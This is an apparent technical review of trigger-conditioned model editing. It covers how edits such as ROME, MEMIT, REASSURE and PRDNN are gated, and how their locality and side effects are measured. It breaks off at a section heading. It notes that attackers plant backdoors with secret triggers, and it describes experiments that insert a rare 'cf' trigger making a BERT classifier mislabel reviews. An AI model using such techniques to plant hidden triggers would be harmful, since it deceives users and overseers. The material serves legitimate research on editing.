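# Trigger-conditioned model editing and the precision of behaviour edits in neural networks

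## What a triggered edit is and how its precision is measured

A triggered edit is a change to a trained neural network meant to alter its behaviour only on inputs that match a specified trigger. The trigger may be a whole prompt, a single word or phrase, a topic, or a region of the input space. Engineers make such edits to correct a wrong answer, replace an outdated fact, or add a temporary behaviour such as a holiday greeting. Attackers use similar techniques to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. *Editable Neural Networks*, an early paper, posed the problem as patching a mistake on one sample without influencing behaviour on other samples.

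The precision of an edit is how closely the inputs it affects match the inputs it should affect. Measuring it requires knowing something about how a network represents its inputs, because most edits are triggered by that internal representation rather than by matching the text itself.

### Hidden states, detectors and outputs

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state, and the network uses the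 last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) works mainly with a small transformer with twelve layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

The feed-forward block matters most for editing. For a hidden state z it computes

FFN(z) = W_out φ(W_in z) = Σ_u φ(w_u · z) c_u

Here w_u is one row of the matrix W_in and c_u is the matching column of W_out. Together they form a unit, and each layer of Oskin's model has 3,072 units. The dot product w_u · z multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. The activation function φ suppresses low values (ReLU, a common choice, sets negative values to zero). The row therefore detects a pattern in the hidden state, and when the pattern is present, the unit outputs the column scaled by the activation.

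Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this reading on a 16-layer language model. They call the rows keys and the columns values. They sampled 160 keys and, for each key, retrieved the 25 text openings from the training data that activated it most strongly. They then asked graduate students to look for patterns, and the students found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed the text that activated its key most strongly in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, the agreement was close to zero.

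Trained detectors also tend to respond to several patterns. The students found 3.6 patterns per key on average, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. Altering an existing unit will therefore usually affect how the model responds to several patterns. Oskin instead wrote a new association into one spare unit. The target token rose from rank 578 to rank 1 among the model's predictions, and the model's average prediction error on held-out text grew by a quarter of one percent. An edit must also have no effect when its trigger is absent. In variants of the model whose activation function never reaches zero, a unit installed in this way added its output on every input, so Oskin had to install a second part to offset it.

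### From match strength to effect

An edit of this kind holds a key vector k, which represents the trigger, and compares it with the hidden state h of the current input. The match strength is a number saying how closely the two agree. A plain dot product will serve, but it also grows with the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity removes the length:

cos(h, k) = (h · k) / (‖h‖ ‖k‖)

The cosine similarity between h and k is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With k = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling h doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine. Some methods instead use the distance between h and k, where a small distance means a strong match.

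The gate is the part of the edit that turns match strength into an effect. In a graded edit, such as the rank-one method ROME, the effect grows with the match, so an input that half resembles the trigger receives roughly half the change. Whether that alters the answer depends on how far the network's preferred answer was ahead of the runner-up. A thresholded edit acts only when the match strength passes a set value. Stored edits such as GRACE and SERAC work this way, and so does conditional steering, which switches a behaviour on depending on the topic. A third design confines the change to a region of the inputs, outside which the edited network computes exactly what the original did. A threshold on hidden states also draws a boundary, but in the network's internal space, where two texts with quite different meanings can lie close together.

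How close hidden states lie to one another varies with the model. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, examined models that answer questions about medical images and found their hidden states crowded into a narrow cone. Unrelated inputs inside such a cone have a high cosine similarity, which leaves little room for a threshold to separate them. The best switching radius for stored edits also differed widely between models, so a radius that worked on one would not necessarily work on another. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) makes use of the same crowding by using the cosine similarity between the representations of two facts to predict whether an edit to one will affect the other, even when the facts have no obvious connection.

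### Scope and the standard measures

Because a question can be worded in many ways, the person making an edit has to decide its scope, which is the full set of inputs on which the edit should act. In a Stanford lecture, *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Mitchell (2022) gives the example of an edit that changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" from Theresa May to Boris Johnson. The scope includes "Who is the PM of the UK?" but not "Why is the sky blue?" Mitchell places three harder questions near the border. The answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" follows from the edit. "Who is the UK deputy PM?" and "Where did Boris Johnson go to university?" are near misses, inputs that resemble the trigger but should keep their old answer. According to Mitchell, edits fail in practice on hard questions like all three of these.

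Researchers score an edit on three measures. Reliability is the share of edited prompts on which the network gives the new answer. Generalisation is the same share on inputs within the scope that were not used to make the edit, usually rephrasings. Locality, which some papers call specificity, is the degree to which behaviour outside the scope stays unchanged. All three are necessary. For example, a lookup table that stores the exact wording of each edited question with its new answer, and sends everything else to the original model, has perfect reliability and locality but fails on paraphrases.

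Locality scores from different papers are often not comparable. *HoReN* (2026) counts the output tokens that stay the same after the edit on unrelated prompts, whether or not the original output was right. Zhu and colleagues count only the previously correct answers that an edit breaks, so a change from one wrong answer to another does not count. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the next-token probability distribution after the edit is from the one before, and so detects shifts too small to change the top choice. The choice of test inputs matters at least as much. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks random contexts, general benchmarks, and contexts in which the tokens affected by the edit are the right continuation. An edit that fails on most near misses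 can still get a high locality score if the test consists of questions like the one about the sky.

An edit's gate can fail in two ways. A false activation occurs when the edit acts on an input outside its scope, and a missed activation occurs when it stays inactive on an input within its scope. Missed activations lower reliability or generalisation. False activations lower locality only if they change the output, since a gate can open on an unrelated prompt without changing the answer. A graded edit acts a little on almost every input, so its count of false activations depends on the threshold below which changes are ignored.

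Editing methods that miss fewer related cases tend to damage more unrelated answers. Zhu and colleagues tested four methods on six models, and none did well on every measure. Methods that used gradients to adjust the weights carried corrections over to related cases but damaged unrelated answers. Stored edits often missed the related cases, though they protected unrelated answers.

### Why unchanged accuracy proves little

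Many papers support the claim that an edit has few side effects by comparing the network's average accuracy on a standard test before and after the edit. Mitchell's lecture uses "drawdown", the fall in accuracy on inputs outside the edit's scope. Both measures show only the net change. If an edit breaks 60 answers out of 1,000 and happens to repair 60 others, accuracy stays the same even though 120 answers have switched between right and wrong.

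The best evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from compressed models, which store their parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared compressed models with their originals and counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy on seven tasks stayed within two percentage points while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 such comparisons from public records. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the models differed on individual questions. The median share of changed questions across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% went from wrong to right, but the test had only 198 questions, and Singh warns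 that an exact balance arises more easily by chance on a test that small.

Damage to a model can correct about as many answers as it breaks. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the probabilities of the model's top answer and the runner-up. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a general-knowledge test, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily, and some of them become correct. Under one 4-bit compression scheme, 5.0% of that model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. Neither paper tested edits, but the explanation isn't specific to compression, so an edit that disturbs a network broadly should also correct about as many answers as it breaks.

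### "Neural Network Surgery"

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, had made the point for edits three years before Dutta and colleagues made it for compression. Their example is a chatbot that engineers tune to answer "happy new year" with the same words. Its overall accuracy may stay the same while it begins to wish a happy new year to anyone who writes "I am happy". To catch such instance-wise side effects they score each ordinary input i before the edit (s_i) and after it (s′_i), and take the Pearson correlation of the two sets of scores:

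C = Σ(s_i − s̄)(s′_i − s̄′) / √[ Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(s′_i − s̄′)² ]

This consistency score is 1 when the network does well and badly on the same inputs as before the edit. It also stays at 1 if every score falls by the same amount, so it has to be used alongside accuracy.

Their remedy was to change as few parameters as possible. They supported it with a theorem about the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that answers yes or no. If an editor may alter only m of the perceptron's d weights, and m is below roughly a third of d, then the set of reachable functions has a VC dimension between m and 2(m+1) log₂(ed/(m+1)). VC dimension is a standard measure of how varied a set of yes-or-no functions is. The theorem therefore limits how many different functions an edit could produce, but not how many inputs get a different answer after a given edit. Changing one weight can reverse a large share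 of a perceptron's answers.

In the main experiments, the trigger was the rare string "cf", inserted at a random place in a film review. The edit had to make a sentiment classifier label negative reviews as positive when they contained the trigger. The classifier was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Ordinary tuning adjusted all of them on data that included triggered examples. The best surgical method, "dynamic surgery", also starts with every parameter free to change. At regular intervals, it returns the parameters that have moved least to their original values and freezes them, until only a set number are still free to change. Another method adds a penalty on the total size of the change. The experimenters repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a five-pixel pattern as the trigger.

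| Task | Method | Parameters changed | Accuracy without trigger | Success with trigger | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | Ordinary tuning | 110 million | 93.26% | 100.0% | 0.697 |
| IMDB reviews | Dynamic surgery | 1,000 | 93.49% | 100.0% | 0.941 |
| SST-2 reviews | Ordinary tuning | 110 million | 90.14% | 100.0% | 0.511 |
| SST-2 reviews | Dynamic surgery | 1,000 | 92.09% | 99.55% | 0.920 |
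| SST-2 reviews | Penalty on change | 22 million | 92.09% | 92.34% | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary tuning | 11 million | 92.72% | 98.56% | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Dynamic surgery | 500 | 94.01% | 98.25% | 0.819 |

In the IMDB rows, ordinary tuning lowered the original classifier's accuracy of 93.59% by only a third of a percentage point, but it changed the results for more reviews than that drop suggests. If each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ordinary tuning's consistency of 0.697 at those accuracies means that about 3.7% of reviews switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With dynamic surgery, about 0.7% switched.

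It is less clear whether the small number of changed parameters explains dynamic surgery's results. On SST-2, the penalty method changed 22 million parameters and reached a higher consistency than dynamic surgery did with 1,000, but it missed more triggers. More than half of the 1,000 parameters belonged to the embedding of "cf", the vector that first represents that token. Text without "cf" never uses those parameters, so changing them cannot affect how the model handles it. A greeting made of common words has no embedding that other text leaves unused, and the results on chatbots were much weaker. Dynamic surgery had to change 5 million of 22 million parameters there, and consistency rose from 0.157 to 0.330 for a planted reply to "May the force be with you", and from 0.312 to 0.390 for the removal of offensive words. Reducing the number of changed parameters also fails beyond some point.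 When Zhang and colleagues let 100,000 randomly chosen BERT parameters change, accuracy on IMDB fell to 65.68% and consistency to 0.143.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that hidden states vary very little along some directions, so even a small, localised change to the weights can overwhelm the signal along them. The consistency score is also computed on ordinary test inputs, which seldom include near misses, so it is a poor measure of how the edit affects them.

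### Rare triggers and long texts

Most of an edit's activations can be false even if it rarely activates on prompts without the trigger. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that the edit acts on all of these and on 0.1% of the others. Among a million prompts, it acts correctly on the 100 that contain the trigger and falsely on about 1,000 that do not, so only about 1 activation in 11 is correct. Even if every false activation changed the output, the edit would still have a locality of 99.9% in a test on unrelated prompts.

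In general, if a share p of prompts lies in the scope, the edit acts on a share r of those and on a share f of the rest, the proportion of correct activations is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

For half the activations in the example to be correct, the false activation rate f must fall to about 1 in 10,000. A small test cannot show that f is this low. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 unrelated prompts still has a 37% chance of producing no false activations. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 10,000, a test needs about 30,000 unrelated prompts with no false activations.

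When the gate checks every position in a text, longer texts are more likely to contain a false activation. If each position activates the edit falsely with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false activation in a text of 1,000 tokens is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per position. Real positions are not independent, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and false activations probably come in clusters. At the same average rate, clustering would leave fewer texts affected, with more false activations in each.

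## Corrections proven to act only in one region of the inputs

Dynamic surgery limits how many parameters an edit changes, but changing even one weight can alter the output on every input. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, instead limited which inputs the edit affects. Their method, REASSURE, keeps all the existing weights and adds a small second network, the patch, whose output is zero except in one region of the inputs and a thin margin around it. They proved that such a patch always exists for networks built from ReLU units.

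### Why a ReLU network has regions

A ReLU unit is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, when it passes its input through unchanged. Both are linear functions, so the whole network is linear as long as no unit switches (strictly, it is "affine", because each step may also add a constant). The inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units form a linear region, which has flat sides because each unit contributes one linear inequality. At a border, a unit switches and the slope of the output changes, but the output doesn't jump.

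Take a network with one input x between 0 and 3 and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 2)

The first unit is active when the input is below 1, and the second when it is above 2, which divides the inputs into three regions. The output falls from 1 to 0 in the first region, stays at 0 between 1 and 2, and rises to 1 in the third.

### Building the patch

Suppose the network's output should be at least 0.5 for x between 1 and 2, but someone notices that it is 0 at x = 1.4. REASSURE corrects this fault in four steps.

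1. Find the region. At 1.4 both units are off, which means that 1 − x ≤ 0 and x − 2 ≤ 0, so the region A runs from 1 to 2. With more inputs, A is the set of points that satisfy a list of n inequalities a_i · x ≤ b_i.

2. Build a support function, which serves as the gate. For each inequality, let u = b_i − a_i · x, which is negative when x violates the inequality. The function s(u) = ReLU(γu + 1) − ReLU(γu) is 1 when u is zero or more, and falls in a straight line to 0 at u = −1/γ. The number γ sets how steep the fall is. The support function combines all the inequalities:

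   g(x) = ReLU( Σ_i s(b_i − a_i · x) − n + 1 )

   It is 1 everywhere in A, and 0 wherever x violates any inequality by 1/γ or more.

3. Choose the smallest linear correction p(x) = cx + d that makes f + p meet the requirement throughout A. "Smallest" means that the largest value of |p| in A is as low as possible. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. In the example, p is 0.5 everywhere.

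4. Combine the two. With K an upper limit on |p| over all inputs, the patch is

   h(x) = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

   Where g = 1 this equals p, and where g = 0 both terms are zero. The repaired network computes f + h.

In the example, K = 0.5, so the patch is 0.5g. The value of γ determines how far the correction extends beyond its intended region.

| γ | Inputs whose output changes | Output at x = 2.05 (originally 0.05) | Slope just above x = 2 (originally 1) |
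|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0.30 | −4 |
| 100 | 0.99 to 2.01 | 0.05 | −49 |

The margin on each side is 1/γ wide. The repaired network is still continuous, so its output must change from the corrected value back to the original one across this margin. Narrowing the margin makes that change more abrupt.

### The guarantees and what they assume

Fu and Li proved that REASSURE finds a patch for any faulty input, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of regions to repair. The patch corrects the whole region containing that input, including any unnoticed faults. No other ReLU network that is linear on the region and meets the requirement has a smaller maximum change.

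When γ is large enough, the repair is provably local, and regions that do not touch A keep exactly their old outputs. Outputs in a neighbouring region may change within the margin, but a region that met the requirement before the repair still meets it.

How large γ must be depends on the surrounding regions. If the example network had another border at 2.05, a patch with γ = 10 would still change the region beyond it, even though that region would not touch A. Leaving that region unchanged would require a γ of at least 20. The theorem proves only that a safe value exists, and Fu and Li left finding a lower bound for γ to future work. Anyone who chooses a γ therefore still has to check that the margin is narrow enough.

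The activation functions must also be piecewise linear, meaning they consist of straight segments. Convolutional image networks with ReLU units qualify. The requirement must be a set of linear inequalities on the outputs, such as "class 3 has the highest score".

### PRDNN and the experiments

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduced PRDNN, the main earlier method with proofs. Changing a weight in a ReLU network normally alters both the slopes within regions and the borders between them. PRDNN separates these effects by keeping two copies of the network. One copy stays unchanged and determines which units are on. The other uses those on and off states to compute the output, and only its weights change. The output then depends linearly on the change to any one layer, so a linear program can find the smallest change to that layer's weights that meets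 the requirement, or prove that none exists.

A small change in weights can affect many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur work through a network that takes a single number as input and whose output needs correcting at 0.5 and 1.5. The smallest repair changes two weights, by 0.6 and 1.13, and alters the output everywhere between 0 and 2. It also makes the output jump when the input is 1. The original output there was −1, and after the repair it is −1.6 just to the left and about −0.47 just to the right.

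Fu and Li compared the two methods on three networks. The first classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images, and has two hidden layers of 256 units. The second, HCAS, is a small network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. The third is a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters, reduced to ten classes. "Average change" in the table is the largest change in any one output, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ordinary inputs.

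| Network | Repaired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, REASSURE | Accuracy after, PRDNN | Average change, REASSURE | Average change, PRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 images | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 0.0011 | 0.0916 |
| HCAS | 87 regions | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| AlexNet | 50 images | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 0.0079 | 0.3096 |

The HCAS experiment also tested whether repairs introduced new faults. The repair enforced the rule that the network should advise "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Before the repair, the mirror-image rule already held in 79 regions. REASSURE broke that rule in none of them, while PRDNN broke it in up to 8% of them when editing the first hidden layer and up to 66% when editing the last.

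On MNIST, the patches seem to have corrected the chosen images and hardly any other misread digit. The 100 repaired images came from the 10,000-image test set, so correcting only those would raise accuracy by one percentage point, which matches the observed rise. The runs with 10, 20 and 50 repairs also show the rise expected from correcting only the chosen images, reaching 98.1%, 98.2% and 98.5%.

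For AlexNet, patches that started from the pixels would have added about 500 million parameters, so Fu and Li started them at the third-from-last hidden layer, which added only about 500,000. The proof of locality therefore applies to the hidden states at that layer, not to the images, and two images that look different to a person can have similar hidden states. Accuracy also fell by 1.8 points.

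### A region is not a meaning

The borders of a linear region come from the network's units and need not match any distinction a person would draw. The regions can also be small. Sotoudeh and Thakur took 100 clean images of digits and, for each one, the straight line of images from the clean version to a foggy version of the same digit. Every image on a line should keep its label. In their network of 88,010 parameters, the 100 lines contained 16,024 region endpoints, two for each region crossed, so a line passed through about 80 regions on average. A patch for only one of those regions would miss most of the other fog levels on its line.

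PRDNN's broader changes helped here. Repairing all 100 lines by changing the last layer raised accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points. In another test, on a collision-avoidance network with 13,350 parameters, the repair corrected 5,176 of 5,466 faulty inputs that it had not used and broke none of 5,466 correct ones. A change that reaches far beyond its target can therefore be harmless, but the method does not guarantee this.

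Repairing every relevant region quickly becomes impractical because, for a network with m units, the expected number of regions in an n-dimensional part of the input space grows roughly as m to the power n. Existing software could list these regions only along lines and planes. The collision-avoidance network has five inputs, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices of its input space.

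A repaired region can also include inputs whose outputs were already acceptable, and REASSURE changes those outputs too because it applies one linear correction to the whole region. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) tested REASSURE on networks that control assistive devices. The repaired networks met the safety constraints in the repaired regions but performed significantly worse there.

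Region-based corrections are even harder to apply to text, because replacing a word moves the input to a different point in one step, so a rephrased question will usually land in a different region. A patch for the original wording would then behave much like a lookup table, with excellent locality but many failures to activate on rephrased questions. Standard transformers also lack exact linear regions, because attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear.

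### Larger networks, narrower guarantees

Later methods handle much larger networks, mostly by proving something only about chosen examples. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, 2023) adjusts the existing weights while holding each chosen input to a fixed pattern of on and off units. It reports better efficiency, scalability and generalisation than PRDNN and REASSURE. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) extended provable editing to BERT sentiment classifiers, aiming for local robustness, which means that the answer stays the same under small changes to an input.

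Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *WARP* what can happen to inputs that a proof does not cover. They repaired BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on sentences that attackers had altered to cause mistakes. Their method edits a layer of 768 by 768 weights just before the classifier. It searches for a small change that puts the right answer ahead by a set margin on every repaired sentence and preserves the network's answers on a second set of examples. The calculation treats the effect of the change as linear, so the method repeats the calculation and then checks the result on the real network.

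The repaired model answered correctly on all the sentences targeted for repair (between 47 and 108, depending on the task and model) and on all the protected examples (800 customer reviews of businesses or 200 sentence pairs). On other ordinary inputs, between 7% and 16% of answers that had been right before the repair became wrong. Without the protected set, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell almost to zero. Hsu and colleagues also certify that the answer cannot change within a certain distance of each repaired example, but they measure that distance between hidden states, so it doesn't correspond to any set of rewordings.

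For models with billions of parameters, the proofs cover still less of the behaviour. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur edited Llama 3 and Qwen 3 so that their gradients satisfy exact constraints on chosen inputs. These gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The method can edit only the last few layers, which keeps the calculation manageable. In *BlockCert* (2025), Andric took models of up to 3 billion parameters, replaced blocks with extracted versions, and certified how far each version could deviate from the original, but only outlined how to certify an edit. A method described later in this report installs a single neuron to detect one prompt, and has a probabilistic guarantee instead.

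*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) comes closer to the original aim of proving that an edit removes one behaviour and preserves others. On piecewise-linear models, including a simplified transformer, its exact proofs cover every possible token sequence and any change to the embeddings up to a set size. For a standard transformer, the method calculates bounds on the outputs instead of exact values. The paper also proves that no finite set of deterministic tests on a model's inputs and outputs can certify that an edit has removed a behaviour, so a proof of removal has to use the network's internal structure.

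## ROME, an edit whose effect grows with the match

Unlike a REASSURE patch, ROME (rank-one model editing) changes a weight matrix that a language model uses on every token, so it can alter the result for any input. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME to test a theory of where such models store facts, not as a practical tool for large-scale editing. Many later editing methods build on it. Its update has a simple formula, so one can calculate how strongly the edit acts on any other input at the edited layer.

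ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being in a city, and the object is Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the object.

### Choosing the layer

Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to look for the layers that matter. It runs the model on the same prompt three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the right answer much less likely. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one hidden state to its value from the normal run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that hidden state carries information about the fact.

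Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring only the outputs of feed-forward blocks around the best layer raised it by 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention blocks at the same token raised it by 1.6 points. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

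*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argued that causal tracing gives little insight into which feed-forward layer to edit, as *Precise Localization of Memories* summarises it. ROME does not trace each fact before editing it. It edits one preset layer per model, which is layer 6 by default in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

### Writing the new fact

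The edit changes the matrix W_out of the chosen layer, here written W. This matrix multiplies k, the vector of all the layer's unit activations, to give Wk. Meng and colleagues call k the key and Wk the value, whereas Geva and colleagues used "key" for a single row of W_in.

With the layer fixed, ROME takes three steps.

1. Compute the key vector k\* of the subject. ROME places short random texts, 2 to 10 tokens long, in front of the subject and records the activations at the subject's last token. It averages over 50 such texts, so that k\* depends less on what precedes the subject.

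2. Find the value vector v\*. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the new answer as likely as possible when it replaces the block's output at the subject's last token. It also penalises any change in the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", to preserve the rest of what the model represents about the subject.

3. Update W so that k\* produces v\*, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

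   Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the uncentered covariance of the keys (the average of kkᵀ, without subtracting the mean), estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. It measures how large ordinary keys tend to be in each direction. The added matrix has rank one, so everything it adds to the output is a multiple of v\* − Wk\*.

### What happens to every other input

Multiplying the new matrix by any other key k gives

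Ŵk = Wk + m(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where m(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The edit shifts the output for every input along the same line, and its match strength, m(k), determines how far. At k\* the match strength is 1, so the subject receives the full shift.

Suppose keys have two entries and C = diag(4, 1), so the average squared first entry of ordinary keys is four times the average squared second entry. With k\* = (1, 1), the denominator is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, so a key (a, b) has match strength (a/4 + b)/1.25.

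| Key k | Cosine similarity to k\* | Share of the shift, m(k) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| (2, 0) | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| (4, −1) | 0.51 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 2 |

The keys (0, 1) and (2, 0) have the same cosine similarity to k\*, but (0, 1) receives twice as much of the shift. The factor C⁻¹ gives less weight to the first direction because many unrelated keys have a large component in it, so agreement there is weaker evidence that the text mentions the subject. The match strength also grows with the length of the key. It can be negative, and the output then moves away from the new answer.

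The edit has no effect on the key (4, −1) only because the key's two contributions cancel exactly. In this example, the unaffected keys all lie on a single line through the origin. With more entries, they lie on a hyperplane, so ROME's edit has at least a small effect on almost every key.

The shift is still small for most inputs. The update minimises the average squared shift over the sampled keys, and its formula gives a root-mean-square match strength of 1/√(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) over those keys. If k\* is a typical key, the quantity under the root roughly equals the number of entries in a key. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so the typical match strength would be about 1/80. Keys that resemble k\* can have a much higher match strength.

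### Why a graded shift can flip an answer abruptly

As with compression, a small disturbance changes the model's top answer only if it overcomes that answer's margin over the runner-up. For an edit, this margin is easiest to express in logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities.

Suppose the old answer to a prompt leads the new one by M, and the full shift would move the difference by G in favour of the new answer. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, the answer flips once m(k) exceeds M/G. With M = 3 and G = 10, this happens at a match strength of 0.3. At 0.2, the old answer has 73% of the two tokens' combined probability, and at 0.4 the new answer has 73%. The keys (0, 1) and (2, 0) from the table would both flip the answer. If the old answer led by 6 instead, only (0, 1) would.

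Each prompt thus has its own threshold, although ROME never sets one. A more forceful edit has a larger G, which lowers the threshold for every prompt. ROME's edits are forceful. When Meng and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 XL, the new answer went from being on average 4.8 percentage points less probable than the true one to 97.9 points more probable.

### The first tests, on neighbouring subjects

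To measure leakage, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. One statement makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Each statement comes with rephrased prompts and with "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the old answer, such as Montesquieu, whose mother tongue was also French. The score is how often the true answer remains more probable than the inserted one on the neighbourhood prompts.

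The results for GPT-J were as follows. Constrained fine-tuning retrains one layer with a cap on how far each weight may move.

| Method | Edited prompt, new answer ahead | Rephrased prompts, new answer ahead | Neighbours, true answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

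ROME was the only method in the comparison whose edits carried over to rephrasings and left most neighbouring facts intact. An older test, zsRE, did not show this difference between methods because it draws its unrelated facts at random. On GPT-2 XL, every method scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on those facts, close to the unedited model's 24.2%.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT (mass-editing memory in a transformer) spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. It no longer requires k\* to produce v\* exactly, but balances inserting new facts against preserving old outputs. For a single fact and a single layer, its formula gives ROME's match strengths, all reduced by the same factor.

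### Mentioning the subject earlier in the prompt

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts do not mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) created CounterFact+ by placing the edited statement before each of these prompts. For example, the model had to complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the true answer remained more probable than the inserted one.

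| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

Part of the fall comes from the added sentence itself, which contains the word "English". Language models tend to repeat recent words, so even the unedited GPT-J dropped by 20 points. ROME's score dropped by 46 points, MEMIT's by 42 and that of constrained fine-tuning by 25. ROME therefore fell about 26 points more than the unedited model. Constrained fine-tuning did better than ROME and MEMIT here, but in the earlier test it had carried over to fewer than half of the rephrasings.

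The formula for m(k) suggests why the added sentence does so much damage. At the name "Danielle Darrieux" the match strength is close to 1, as it should be, and the block writes the new value into the hidden state there. Attention then makes that value available to every later position, including the one where the model has to name Montesquieu's language. The gate is triggered by Darrieux's name, although the edit was meant to apply to only one question about her.

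Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such cases "loud facts". In one example, they edited a smaller GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also raised the score of "Vatican". Comparing only the old and new answers would miss this side effect, so they also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all possible next tokens. On GPT-J, moving from CounterFact to CounterFact+ raised this divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning.

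### Other facts about the same subject

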